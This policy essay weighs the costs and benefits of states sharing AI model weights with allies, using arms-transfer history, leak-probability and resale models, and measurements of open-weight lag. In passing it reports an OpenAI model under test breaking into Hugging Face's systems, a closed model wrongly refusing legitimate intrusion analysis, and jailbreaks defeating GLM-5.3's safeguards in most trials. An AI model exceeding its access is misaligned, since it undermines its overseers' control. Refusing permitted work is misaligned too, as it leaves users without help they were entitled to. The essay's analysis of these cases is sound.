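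This compromise is harder to apply to AI. Users change a model's behaviour by altering its weights, the same numbers that run it, so a developer cannot easily supply a working copy that the recipient cannot modify. Withholding the training data and methods makes it harder for the recipient to build the next model but does not stop it from removing the safety training from this one. Hosted access is closer to an F-35 sale, and it exposes the customer to what Drayson feared, as foreign users of Fable 5 discovered in June 2026.

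### Intelligence and the rule on passing it on

Intelligence services routinely share copyable secrets with each other under a rule called originator control. A service that receives a report may not publish it or pass it on without the consent of the service that supplied it. In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, a European Court of Human Rights case about surveillance, one government explained that without this assurance states might refuse to share information at all.

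A British court tested the rule in the case of Binyam Mohamed, a British resident whom the United States had held at Guantanamo Bay. Mohamed said British authorities had been involved in his torture under American control. British judges had seen seven paragraphs summarising American intelligence about his treatment, and the Foreign Secretary certified in August 2008 that disclosing them would seriously harm intelligence sharing with the United States. According to Fisher (2010), the Obama administration then made the threat to intelligence sharing explicit.

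In February 2010 the Court of Appeal ordered publication anyway, and the government published the paragraphs. One of the judges, Lord Neuberger, had been inclined to defer to the Foreign Secretary, but changed his mind after an American court described the mistreatment in published findings, as Human Rights Law Centre's *Torture, Executive Accountability and the Rule of Law* explains. Little of the information was therefore still secret. The British government said that the ruling upheld what it called the control principle, which it described as essential to the relationship, according to Common Dreams' *Binyam Mohamed torture evidence must be revealed, judges rule* (2010). The alliance carried on. In 2013 Parliament passed the Justice and Security Act, which prevents courts from ordering the disclosure of sensitive intelligence in cases of this kind.

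Britain changed its own law partly to reassure a supplier, which suggests that the rule gets its force from the supplier's ability to stop sending intelligence. The originator cannot stop a recipient from copying a report, but a government that relies on next month's intelligence has a strong reason not to leak this month's. The threat works less well on individuals. The surveillance case arose from documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor for the American National Security Agency, copied and gave to journalists in 2013. They included files from the agency's British counterpart that Britain had shared with the United States, a government it trusted.

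A state that supplied successive versions of an AI model could use the same threat, because the recipient would want the next version. Breaches would be harder to notice, though. An originator can see when a newspaper prints its report, but it may never learn that a recipient has copied a weights file for a third country. More is also at stake with weights, because the recipient gets everything the model can do, whereas a single report usually reveals a few facts and the originator can remove the details that would identify its source.

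### Locks for other countries' bombs

States sometimes want a rival to have one of their military secrets. An accidental or unauthorised nuclear explosion could start a war that harms everyone, so nuclear states have reason to help even their rivals prevent one. A permissive action link, for example, is a lock that keeps a weapon from being used until someone enters the right code. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, compares four American decisions on sharing such technology in *Keep your enemies safer*.

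In the early 1960s American officials let the Soviet Union know about the locks on American nuclear weapons and the basic ideas behind them. After the Cold War, American and Russian weapons laboratories worked together on more complicated safety and security measures. The United States withheld lock technology from China in the 1990s and from Pakistan after 2001, although it helped Pakistan with simpler security measures.

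His explanation depends on how complex the technology is. A government can convey a basic idea in a conversation or a speech, but scientists have to teach complicated devices in person, which requires trust built through earlier cooperation. American and Russian laboratories had built that trust by working together. Contacts with Chinese laboratories were more limited and collapsed in the late 1990s amid accusations of espionage. Pakistan worried that American locks might contain a hidden way to disable its weapons, much as Drayson worried about the F-35.

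Four cases are too few to show that trust decided the outcomes, and the cases also differ in other ways. The two successes involved Moscow, which already had thousands of warheads and would gain little military advantage from better locks. China and Pakistan had much smaller arsenals, and a lock that makes a weapon safer to deploy might encourage them to keep more weapons ready for use. American officials could have refused for that reason even if the scientists had known each other well.

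RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws on the same history. It acknowledges that Washington may have its own interest in making Chinese AI safer and that contacts between experts now could make cooperation possible later. But it warns that technical help would also advance China's capabilities, and suggests that risk-management protocols and incident reporting may be safer subjects. NTI (2026), a group that works to reduce nuclear dangers, reports that strategic competition has since derailed official US-Chinese engagement on nuclear security, although experts from the two countries met near Beijing in July.

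A state that shares weights needs to teach the recipient much less. Running a very large model takes engineering skill, but widely available software and hired specialists can supply most of it. The supplier therefore loses the oversight it would have with its own engineers on site. Methods for making a model safe may be closer to Ding's complex technologies, since much of the skill lies with the people who train the model.

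### What suppliers kept for themselves

The United States sold Britain F-35 aircraft but kept the source code. Intelligence services tend to pass on what an agent learned without identifying the agent. Both arrangements give the recipient something useful while the supplier keeps the means of producing more. China, by contrast, gave Pakistan a nuclear weapon design, which later reached Libya.

A recipient government's promise of secrecy is also less reliable if many people can access the secret. Snowden acted against his government's wishes, and Khan probably did too when the advanced designs left Pakistan. A supplier of weights would therefore need to know who can access the file in the ally's data centres and what those people are paid, as well as whether it can trust the ally's ministers.

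These cases are a poor basis for estimating the chance of a leak, because recipients that kept a secret caused no scandal and nobody has counted the copies that went unnoticed. They are more informative about how long a secret stays valuable. The design of the warhead that China tested in 1966 was still worth offering to Libya 35 years later, whereas an AI model can fall behind its successors within months. A supplier of weights may be giving up an advantage that it would soon have lost anyway, although an outdated model can still do everything it could do when it was new.

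## How does copying change the costs and benefits of sharing?

The transfers of missiles, centrifuges and warhead designs involved the same gains and losses in different proportions, and one inequality can represent them all. A supplier does better by sharing than by refusing if

A − K − E − qL > 0.

A is the supplier's gain from a stronger or more grateful partner. K is the materiel it gives up. E is the exclusivity it loses to the recipient, which may later become less friendly. L is the harm to the supplier if the capability spreads to someone it didn't choose, and q is the probability of that. The expected harm is qL, so a 10 percent chance of a loss worth 50 counts as 5.

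For Patriot interceptors, K outweighs the other terms whenever stocks are low. For nuclear help, K was close to zero, so the decision depended on the other terms. In Kroenig's account, powerful states faced a large E, and a shared enemy raised A. His remaining condition, pressure from a superpower, is not included in these terms and would add a penalty for sharing.

The zero on the right stands for refusing, but refusing also has consequences. In Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian AI company Cohere said that governments, in response to American limits on the strongest models, would work with American technology where they could and "build around what we can't". A partner that is refused may build its own model or go to a rival supplier. The term A therefore has to include whatever the supplier avoids by not refusing, and A can be large even if sharing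 earns no gratitude.

### Missiles and weights in the same sum

Suppose a state is deciding whether to arm five allies. The numbers in the table are invented and the units are arbitrary. For each ally it arms, the state gains 7 from having a stronger partner and loses 2 from reduced exclusivity.

| | Missiles for five allies | Weights for the same five |
|---|---|---|
| A, gain from stronger partners | 35 | 35 |
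| K, materiel given up | 20 | 0 |
| E, exclusivity lost to the five | 10 | 10 |
| q, chance of onward transfer | 5% | 26% |
| L, harm if it happens | 10 | 100 |
| A − K − E − qL | 4.5 | −1.3 |

The supplier should send the missiles but keep the weights. Handing over the weights would cost it nothing, saving 20 on materiel compared with sending the missiles, but would raise the expected harm from onward transfer from 0.5 to about 26.

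Both q and L are higher for weights because the recipient can also copy them for free. An ally can pass on weights and still have them, whereas passing on interceptors would leave it with fewer. Whoever receives the weights can then make further copies.

The result depends heavily on the harm L, which is the hardest number to estimate. If L were 50, sharing the weights would come out at about 12, much better than sharing the missiles. The American agency NTIA called the added military risk from open weights unknown, and a government that doesn't know whether L is 50 or 100 can't use this calculation to decide whether to share.

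### How many holders can keep a secret?

The 26 percent comes from a simple model of leaks. Assume that each ally holding the weights has a 3 percent chance each year of losing control of them, and that the allies' leaks are independent of one another. One ally keeps the secret for a year with probability 0.97. Five allies over two years make ten holder-years, so

q = 1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.26.

With fifteen allies there are thirty holder-years, and q rises to about 60 percent.

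Three percent is an assumption, and evidence from other secrets supports a wide range around it. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) estimated how often insiders give secrets away, using three that eventually came out. One was the American National Security Agency's internet surveillance, which Snowden exposed after about six years. The paper counted all 30,000 of the agency's staff as insiders and estimated roughly 4 leaks per million people per year. The rate for flawed forensic work at the FBI, based on 500 people and six years, was about 60 times higher.

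In Grimes's formula, if N insiders each have a yearly chance p of leaking, the chance of a leak in a year is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. An ally would reach a 3 percent yearly chance with about 7,600 insiders at the lower estimate of p, but with only about 130 at the higher one. A defence ministry and its contractors could plausibly have either number. Grimes deliberately overcounted the insiders, which lowers the estimated rate per person, but he used only secrets that came out, which raises it. His formula also leaves out theft by outsiders, which is probably the bigger danger for a file that foreign intelligence services want.

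Allies also differ in how well they keep secrets. Four allies that each have a 1 percent yearly risk of a leak have about an 8 percent chance of at least one leak over two years. Adding a fifth ally with a 20 percent yearly risk raises that to 41 percent, so the choice of the fifth ally matters far more than the number of allies. The formula also assumes that leaks are independent, which is doubtful. If all the allies run the weights on the same flawed software, one intruder could steal them from several allies. For a given average risk, shared flaws make the number of allies matter less than the formula implies.

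Under the formula, sharing with many allies can benefit the supplier even when sharing with a few would harm it. The first ally to receive the weights adds 5.9 percentage points to the chance of a leak over two years, but the sixteenth adds only 2.4, because by then the weights will probably leak anyway. Yet each ally brings the same net gain of 5 in the example. With L at 100, the supplier loses 0.9 by sharing with one ally and 1.3 by sharing with five, but gains 15.1 by sharing with fifteen.

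Copyability pushes a supplier towards sharing with nobody or with many. States don't share missiles this way, because each additional recipient uses about as much materiel as the last. The effect is weaker in practice because allies are not interchangeable. A government would start with the most valuable and careful ones, so the fifteenth would probably bring a benefit of less than 5 and have more than a 3 percent chance of leaking.

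### What a lead is worth as it runs out

Exclusivity in AI does not last, because other developers catch up. Let T be the number of months until the recipient and everyone else can get a comparable model elsewhere. If each month of exclusivity is worth a fixed amount, then the value of exclusivity, E, is proportional to T, and a supplier that waits until half its lead is gone loses half as much by sharing as it would have at the start.

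The expected harm from a leak is roughly proportional to the square of the remaining lead, because a shorter lead leaves less time for a leak to happen and gives whoever gets the file fewer months to benefit from it. If five allies each have a 3 percent chance of leaking the weights per year and twelve months of lead remain, the weights reach an unintended party about 26 days early on average, counting cases with no leak as zero. With three months left, the average is under two days.

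Suppose the supplier gains 1 for each month its allies have the model early, after subtracting the lost exclusivity, and loses 20 for each month an unintended party has it early. If the supplier shares the model as soon as it is finished, when it has a twelve-month lead, it loses about 5.4 overall. If it waits eight months, it gains about 2. If it waits a year, it gains nothing, because by then the allies can get something just as good without its help.

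Waiting until a model is old to share it reduces the gain as well as the risk, because an ally that can download an equivalent has little reason to be grateful. A supplier that wants something in return has to share the model while it is still valuable, which means accepting some risk.

The Biden administration wrote an expiring lead into an export rule in January 2025. Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) explains that the rule restricted exports of the weights of closed models above a certain threshold, which rose automatically as open-weight models improved. No existing model reached the threshold then, and the Trump administration later dropped the rule. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) describes the June 2026 order against Anthropic as a step towards a different arrangement, in which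 countries would receive different versions of the same American systems. That arrangement would also keep the newest capabilities at home while giving partners some access.

How soon an adversary could get the same capability without the shared weights depends on which adversary the supplier is worried about. A rival state needs a comparable model, which it may build within months. A terrorist group needs one that is cheap enough to run. *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, by the policy researcher Helen Toner, points out that the cost of training the best model keeps rising while the cost of reproducing any fixed level of performance falls quickly. Toner estimates that a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often be done on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. She compares this to a world in which a bomb needs less and less uranium, until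 inspectors have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

Toner calls the period before a dangerous capability becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer", during which governments can harden power grids or stockpile protective equipment. If a supplier shares a model during this period and the weights leak, everyone has less time to prepare. Sharing it once the capability is widely available adds little harm, although terrorists with an old model are still dangerous.

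### What a supplier can charge when buyers can resell

States seldom sell secrets to allies for cash, but they expect military bases, contracts, votes and loyalty in return. A recipient that can copy a secret can also trade it for favours. *Reselling Information* (Ali, Chen-Zion and Lillethun, 2020) shows how far such resale lowers what the original holder can earn.

In one model, a seller has information that is worth v to each of n buyers, and all of them can use it at once. Pairs meet at random and bargain, and whoever is selling gets a share w of the gains from the deal. If buyers could not resell the information, the original seller would earn wv from each of them, or nwv in total. If they can, each buyer becomes a competing seller after buying it.

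Once two parties hold the information, its price falls towards zero. A buyer who turns down an offer loses only a short wait, because another seller will come along, but a seller who turns down a buyer may lose the sale to a competitor. The price reaches zero only in the limit, when meetings are very frequent, but it is low well before that. In the paper's example with two buyers and equal bargaining power, the formula for the later sale simplifies to

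price = r / (2r + λ) × v,

where λ is how often any two parties meet and r is the rate at which they discount the future. If two governments can make a deal about once a year and discount the future at 5 percent a year, the price is 1/22 of the information's value, or less than 5 percent.

Buyers can foresee this, so none wants to pay a high price for something that will soon be almost free. The seller's best response is to choose one buyer and refuse the others until that buyer has paid. Nobody else will have a copy to sell, so the chosen buyer can't wait for a cheaper one and pays wv. But the seller can do this only once. With fifteen buyers and a bargaining share w of one half, its total earnings fall from 7.5v to 0.5v.

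The seller can recover the rest of its revenue by collecting payment before release. It creates fourteen tokens with no value of their own for its fifteen buyers, and releases the information only after selling them all. The one buyer without a token must then pay wv to get the information first, after which the token holders can get it for almost nothing. A token is therefore worth about wv, the payment it lets its owner avoid. Because there is one token fewer than there are buyers, competition pushes the price close to wv. The seller earns about wv from each of the fifteen buyers, as if resale were impossible. It doesn't need a contract committing it to wait, because releasing the information early would ruin the market for the remaining tokens.

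A state can do the equivalent of selling tokens by collecting favours before it hands over the weights. The United States did something similar with chips. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the Emirati company G42 sold its holdings in Chinese firms, removed its Huawei equipment and partnered with Microsoft in exchange for access to Nvidia's processors. The terms took months to negotiate. Collecting first also shifts the risk to the recipient, which must trust the supplier to deliver. Allies that paid for 60 Patriot missiles and then waited for Washington's approval might be reluctant to buy AI models on the same terms.

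The theorem needs changes before it applies to governments. Ali and colleagues assume that all the buyers are there from the start, and acknowledge that the seller may earn nothing from those who arrive later, but new governments will keep asking for AI models. Ali and colleagues also leave out any harm that one holder suffers when others obtain the information, although they cite earlier work by Muto in which that harm deters resale. It would often deter allies from passing on model weights. Poland would not trade American weights to Russia for any favour Russia could plausibly offer. An ally is more likely to share them with a friend of its own whom the supplier distrusts, as Pakistan apparently did when it gave China access to its American F-104 fighters.

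The theorem also covers only one part of A, the favours a supplier can ask for in return. A supplier that wants an ally to be strong still benefits if the ally gets the weights from a third country. Resale should therefore discourage a government that shares to gain influence more than one that shares because it needs capable partners in a war. A government with a better model on the way will also have something new to offer, so the collapse in price applies to each version and not to the whole relationship.

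### Who weighs which term

Much of the disagreement about sharing AI comes from people estimating the same costs and benefits differently. In 2025 Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, argued for non-proliferation. They hold that rival superpowers share an interest in keeping dangerous weights from spreading to terrorists and other rogue actors. Toner summarises their programme as tracking advanced chips, protecting weights from theft, and building safeguards into the models. For the contest between the superpowers themselves, they propose a form of deterrence in which each side could sabotage the other's bid for dominance.

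Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang give most weight to L, but the harm they have in mind differs from the one in Kroenig's account of nuclear proliferation. In his account, a new nuclear state mainly constrains powerful states, so weaker suppliers such as France could help at little risk to themselves. A pandemic engineered with a leaked model would also harm the country that released the model. Governments with weaker models therefore have a reason to guard their weights if they believe in this danger, whatever they think of American power. Many governments may not believe in it, or may expect the attackers to choose another country.

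Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, reject non-proliferation as a policy for AI in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They argue that nuclear controls were partly enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium, while AI has no comparable physical bottleneck. They put the gap between the best models and publicly available ones at a few months at most. Controls meant to create a longer gap would have to cover open-weight models, hosted access and perhaps the movement of researchers. They point to the American government's attempt to restrict exports of encryption software, which anyone could also copy. The government opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software, and later rolled back the restrictions. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin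 and Rosenwasser, 2026) also argues that export controls cannot stop the spread of frontier AI.

These objections reduce the share of L that a supplier could prevent by refusing, but not L itself. The inequality should include only the harm that sharing adds, which is small if an adversary will soon have a substitute anyway. Commey's model gives a way to calculate this share. If an adversary without access finds a substitute at a constant yearly rate λ, and a government discounts future harm at a yearly rate ρ, then withholding the AI model still leaves the adversary a fraction λ/(λ + ρ) of the discounted use it would have had from an immediate release. With Commey's illustrative values of 0.95 for λ and 0.35 for ρ, the fraction is 73 percent, so withholding prevents only 27 percent of the adversary's discounted use. Ordinary defenders, such as small companies trying to secure their software,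 find substitutes more slowly in this example, at a rate of 0.70, and lose 33 percent of their discounted use.

Restriction can thus hurt defenders more than the adversaries it targets, but that alone doesn't make release the better choice. Attackers who have neither the money nor the skill to find a substitute gain nearly the full capability from a release. Commey compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, and permanent control was the best in 18 percent of them. That share fell to 8 percent with narrower ranges for the assumptions and rose to 32 percent with wider ones. The percentages are not probabilities. The calculation also adds up costs and benefits for society as a whole, whereas a government would count harm to its own citizens more heavily than benefits to foreign software companies.

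Advocates of tight American control are often more worried about E. For *The AI Export Dilemma*, Winter-Levy (2024) interviewed officials, companies and analysts in several countries and found three schools of thought, which he calls control, diffusion and leverage. The best-known case for control came from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who expected breakthroughs within a few years that could change the balance of power. He opposed building the most important data centres in the Gulf states, where a host government could steal the weights or even seize the buildings. Others in this school fear that spreading frontier AI to more countries would add competitors to the race, each with a reason to skimp on safety.

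The diffusion school gives most weight to A. The investor Marc Andreessen has called for American open models to spread freely so that Western AI dominates the world. Others point out that switching is costly for customers who have built on one country's technology, which gives the first supplier an advantage. They cite Britain's restrictions on textile machinery exports during the Industrial Revolution, which they think mostly limited British companies' markets. Ball, a researcher who opposes controls on models, adds that AI systems carry the values of the countries that make them.

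Winter-Levy attributes much of the disagreement between supporters of control and supporters of diffusion to how soon each side expects AI to transform the world. If a breakthrough could give one country a sudden and decisive advantage, even a short lead is valuable enough to justify refusing to share with close allies. If AI resembles electricity, as Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe have argued, the advantage goes to countries that use it widely over decades, and a few months' lead matters little. People who agree on the facts about leaks and copying can therefore still reach opposite conclusions about sharing.

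A state that publishes weights can't charge for them, but the theorem about resale does not count against diffusion, because the argument for diffusion does not depend on that revenue. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes a Chinese strategy of giving away the models, selling the technology around them and controlling the resulting dependence, as Huawei did with telecom networks. Cloud services, chips and engineers are rival goods, so a customer can't copy them for its neighbours. The supplier's influence comes from whatever the recipient still has to buy, so a recipient with its own chips and engineers may depend very little on the supplier.

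The third school, leverage, would trade access for specific concessions. Lennart Heim of RAND and Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI would ask recipients to report AI incidents and protect weights from theft, which would lower q. Others want military basing rights or reduced ties to Huawei in return, which would raise A. Winter-Levy warns that a government can overestimate what its technology is worth and lose the deal to China, and that country quotas could offend allies by publicly ranking how far Washington trusts them. CNAS (2025), an American defence think tank, recommends different offers for different partners, some to draw Brazil and India towards the United States and others to give Australia and Britain a closer role as trusted partners in frontier AI. Leverage suits chips better than weights, because a supplier can withhold next year's chips but cannot take back a file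 it has already sent.

### When copyability makes a supplier more willing

Comparing the two columns of the table gives a general condition. Write m for missiles and w for weights, and assume that the partner would be worth the same to the supplier either way. Copyability makes the supplier more willing to share if

K > (E_w − E_m) + (q_w L_w − q_m L_m).

The supplier gains more from sharing weights than from sending missiles only if the materiel it saves exceeds the additional exclusivity it loses plus the additional expected harm from onward transfer. In the five-ally example, this is true if L_w is below about 78. Between 78 and 95, the supplier would still share the weights, but it would gain less than from sending missiles. Above 95, it would refuse to share them.

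Sharing weights spares a supplier a large loss only if it would otherwise have to give up scarce equipment. Patriot interceptors are scarce in this way, but most weapons that the United States sent to Ukraine were not. Sharing weights instead of a warhead design spares the supplier nothing, because the design is just as easy to copy. A government that used to think of military aid mainly as designs and know-how therefore has no new reason to be generous.

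The right side depends on the supplier's rank among AI powers. The state with the best model has the most exclusivity to lose, and a leak could hand its advantage to its main rival. If a state's models are a year behind, recipients can already get better ones, at least through hosted access, so E is close to zero. For the same reason, the state loses little if its weights leak, and it may even welcome a leak if cheap models everywhere take customers from the leader. Sharing still brings it partners and buyers for its other technology. Copyability should therefore make a trailing state more willing to share and the leader more guarded. This resembles Kroenig's finding that stronger suppliers share less, except that strength here means the quality of a state's models rather than its ability to invade.

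Misuse by terrorists or criminals is the main exception, because the harm does not depend on who leads. As a trailing state's models improve, they eventually become good enough for someone to use against that state's hospitals, banks or power stations. L is then no longer small for that state, even if it still trails the leader.

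## How much power does a copy of the weights hand over?

In the calculations for the five allies, anyone with a copy of the weights counted as having the model's full capability. This is roughly right for answer quality, because the weights contain everything the model learned in training. But a recipient still needs chips to run the model and people who can set it up, and its copy will not improve when the supplier releases a new model.

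### Fitting the model into memory

Kimi K3 takes up 1.56 terabytes, and nearly all of it has to sit in the fast memory attached to the chips for the model to run at a useful speed. K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so much of it consists of blocks called experts. It has 896 of them and sends each token (a word or part of a word) through only 16. The chipmaker AMD puts the weights active for any one token at about 103 billion out of 2.78 trillion, or 3.7 percent. This reduces the arithmetic but not the memory required because, as the hosting company Featherless explains, nobody can predict which experts the next token will need, so all of them have to be within immediate reach. A holder can keep some in a server's ordinary memory, which is cheaper, but the model then stalls whenever a token needs one of them.

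Nvidia's B300, a current data-centre chip, has 288 gigabytes of fast memory, so the weights alone need

1,560 ÷ 288 ≈ 5.4,

or six chips. Servers usually have eight, which gives 2,304 gigabytes and leaves 744 for the text the model is working on. Eight of the earlier B200 chips have 1,536 gigabytes between them, 24 too few, so an owner of B200s needs a second server. The version of K3 that one user rounded to about 2.7 bits per weight would fit on four B300s.

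The model can run on a single eight-chip server. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips, but the hosting company Northflank interprets this as advice for serving many users at a good speed.

### Serving thousands of agents

Governments would want the model mostly for agents, meaning copies that work through long tasks on their own. Suppose that in an hour each agent reads 500,000 tokens and writes 100,000. Thunder Compute, which rents out chips, lists K3's hosted price as 3 dollars per million tokens read and 15 dollars per million written. An hour of one agent's work then costs

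0.5 × 3 + 0.1 × 15 = 3 dollars,

and 10,000 agents cost 30,000 dollars an hour. If a B300 rents for 5 dollars an hour, which is also an assumption, that money would pay for 6,000 chips. Unless sellers are subsidising their customers, 10,000 agents therefore need at most about 6,000 chips. The true number is probably several times lower, because the price also has to cover profit, staff and idle hours.

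The table applies that cautious ratio, 0.6 chips per agent, to three holders of the same file. The chip counts are invented.

| Holder | Chips | Agents at once | Chip rental per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small group | 8 | about 13 | 960 dollars |
| Mid-sized state | 6,000 | 10,000 | 720,000 dollars |
| Great power | 600,000 | 1 million | 72 million dollars |

Each agent is equally capable in all three rows. The small group could search one program for flaws or get expert help with one project. The mid-sized state could give several ministries thousands of agents to do programming and analysis around the clock, but it would have to set priorities among the ministries, since computing time used by the army is unavailable to the health service. The great power could do all of this at once and still have many agents working on its next model. For work that divides neatly among agents, the mid-sized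 state would need a year to do what the great power could do in under four days.

Unlike weights, computing power can't be shared without giving some of it up. A supplier that gives the weights to a mid-sized ally therefore keeps most of its advantage in scale. This limits a rival great power, the recipient the supplier fears most, the least, because it would already have the chips if it obtained the weights through a leak.

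The recipient avoids the training run. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, took 9.7 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. K3 needs roughly two operations per active weight, or about 2 × 10¹¹ per token, so the same amount of arithmetic would run the 10,000 agents for nearly eleven months. The full saving is larger because a developer also pays for data, researchers and failed experiments.

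### When a few chips are enough

One could argue from these numbers that a copy of the weights provides much less power than it seems to, because running a million agents takes hundreds of thousands of chips, which can't be downloaded. This is a good argument about uses that depend on volume, such as mass surveillance, automating a large part of an economy, or speeding up a whole country's research.

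A copy of the weights can be dangerous even without much computing when a harm needs only one good answer. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a test of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August 2026. The model studied security fixes for Firefox that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users, and worked out how to attack browsers that lacked them. It succeeded against six releases, using about 1,000 dollars of computing for each. At 5 dollars per chip-hour, that is 200 chip-hours, or a little over a day on one eight-chip server.

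Longer attacks are also cheap to attempt, though harder to finish. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute ran models through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. An attempt cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, and about $85 with comparable closed models. GLM-5.2 kept pace with a strong closed model until about step 11 and then stalled. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so a real one should be harder to attack.

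The number of chips needed for a given level of skill also keeps falling, as Toner observed. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip match the best models from a year or less earlier. If that held for K3, a gaming computer could do in 2027 roughly what takes an eight-chip server now. Better software also helps. In one test, having a small model guess the next few tokens and K3 only check them raised the speed each user saw from 118 to 370 tokens a second. Speed gains don't shrink the file, so they help large operators more than someone who can't afford enough memory.

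Centrifuges were a far stricter bottleneck than chips are. A few dozen of the 10,000 centrifuges that Libya ordered would have been nearly useless, but the handful of chips needed to hold a model's weights can produce answers of full quality, and adding more chips only increases the number of answers. A small group can also rent chips by the hour from a company that may not know what they are for.

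In the supplier's inequality, the need for chips therefore lowers E, the exclusivity the supplier loses, when the recipient has few chips. It does much less to lower L, the harm from a leak, if the supplier is worried about terrorists or criminals.

### Skill, software and data

The skill needed to run a model is easier to get than the hands-on skill that Iraq's enrichment engineers lacked. AMD published instructions for running K3 on eight of its chips when the weights were released, and the necessary software is free.

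For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI for the US government, downloaded the model's weights from Hugging Face and ran them on rented Nvidia chips. Its staff checked the set-up by reproducing Z.ai's own scores on two tests. They also found that mathematics scores fell by 5 to 10 percent without a set of instructions that Z.ai had written for the model. CAISI's scores on a standard programming test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in the instructions, the surrounding software and the amount of text the model may use. An average team would therefore lose some performance, and a ministry without specialists like CAISI's might lose more.

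The harder part is probably connecting the model to an organisation's own work. A general model has not been trained on an ally's radar recordings or tax files. Somebody has to collect and clean that data, decide which systems the agents may access, and check the results. Customers with hosted access have to do the same work, so this limits AI in general more than it limits copies of the weights.

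A copy also gives its holder independence from the model's provider, which hosted access can't. In July 2026 an OpenAI model under test got into Hugging Face's systems. According to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, Hugging Face first asked a closed American model to help analyse the intrusion, but the model's safeguards misclassified the request as attempted hacking and blocked it. The company then did the analysis with GLM-5.2 on its own machines. An ally under attack might value that independence more than access to a model that is a few months more advanced.

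A skilled recipient can improve its copy. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same 700-billion-parameter base model as GLM-5.2, and the company says all the gains came from further training, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. By Z.ai's own measure, GLM-5.3 was 50 percent better at coding than GLM-5.2, which came out about two months earlier. Few governments employ people who could do such training, so most recipients' copies stay unchanged.

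### How far open-weight models trail

How quickly a fixed copy of the weights loses its value depends on how soon others match it. The best evidence is the lag between a closed model first reaching a given level of capability and an open-weight model reaching it too.

Epoch AI combines many tests into one index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best available open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. The open model counted as a match if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of repeated resamplings of the test data. This threshold is generous, and requiring a strictly higher score lengthens the average lag from four months to six. CAISI estimates a model's ability from which tasks it solves and how hard they are, and some of its tests are unpublished. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight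 Models?*, counts the days between the publication of a model's weights and the first public closed model with the same score on a general index.

Two other measurements cover only hacking. AISI compared success rates on 70 short tasks and on longer simulated attacks. Barry at Epoch AI placed GLM-5.3 on an index of cyber tests in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. CAISI's result for DeepSeek V4 Pro covers cybersecurity along with programming, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning, as reported in The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*.

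| Source | Open-weight model | Skill | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | best available, January–May 2026 | general | 4 months (6 if strict) |
| The Decoder, citing CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | general | about 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | general | 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | cyber | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3, July 2026 | general | 95 days |
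| Barry | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | general | 64 days |

The lag depends a lot on the test. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 percent on a set of advanced school mathematics problems, and Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that only selected organisations could use, scored 99.5 percent. On an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and Mythos Preview scored 80 percent. Developers can tune a model to published tests, on purpose or not. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on the public tests and 8 to 10 months on the private ones. Epoch AI warns that its figure may be too low because closed developers don't always release their best models.

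Kimi K3 changed many people's estimates of America's AI lead. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that American policymakers had taken comfort in a lead of six to twelve months until K3 appeared. But K3 did much worse at attacking software. CAISI found that it scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, while Mythos Preview had scored 57 percent. For a government that cares mainly about such skills, the lead is longer than the general indexes suggest.

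That lead is still short. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, reports that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks by itself, an ability Anthropic had announced as a first in Mythos Preview five months earlier. In its tests, simple methods also got round GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has reason to stress the danger, but CAISI and AISI also met little resistance when they asked Z.ai's previous model to develop attacks.

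In most of these measurements, exclusivity lasts two to eight months. The supplier in the five-ally example lost by sharing at once because it had a twelve-month lead. With the same leak rates, it would break even with a lead of about eight months and gain about 1.9 with a lead of five months. The measured lags therefore favour early sharing more than the example did, at least for a supplier content with a modest gain.

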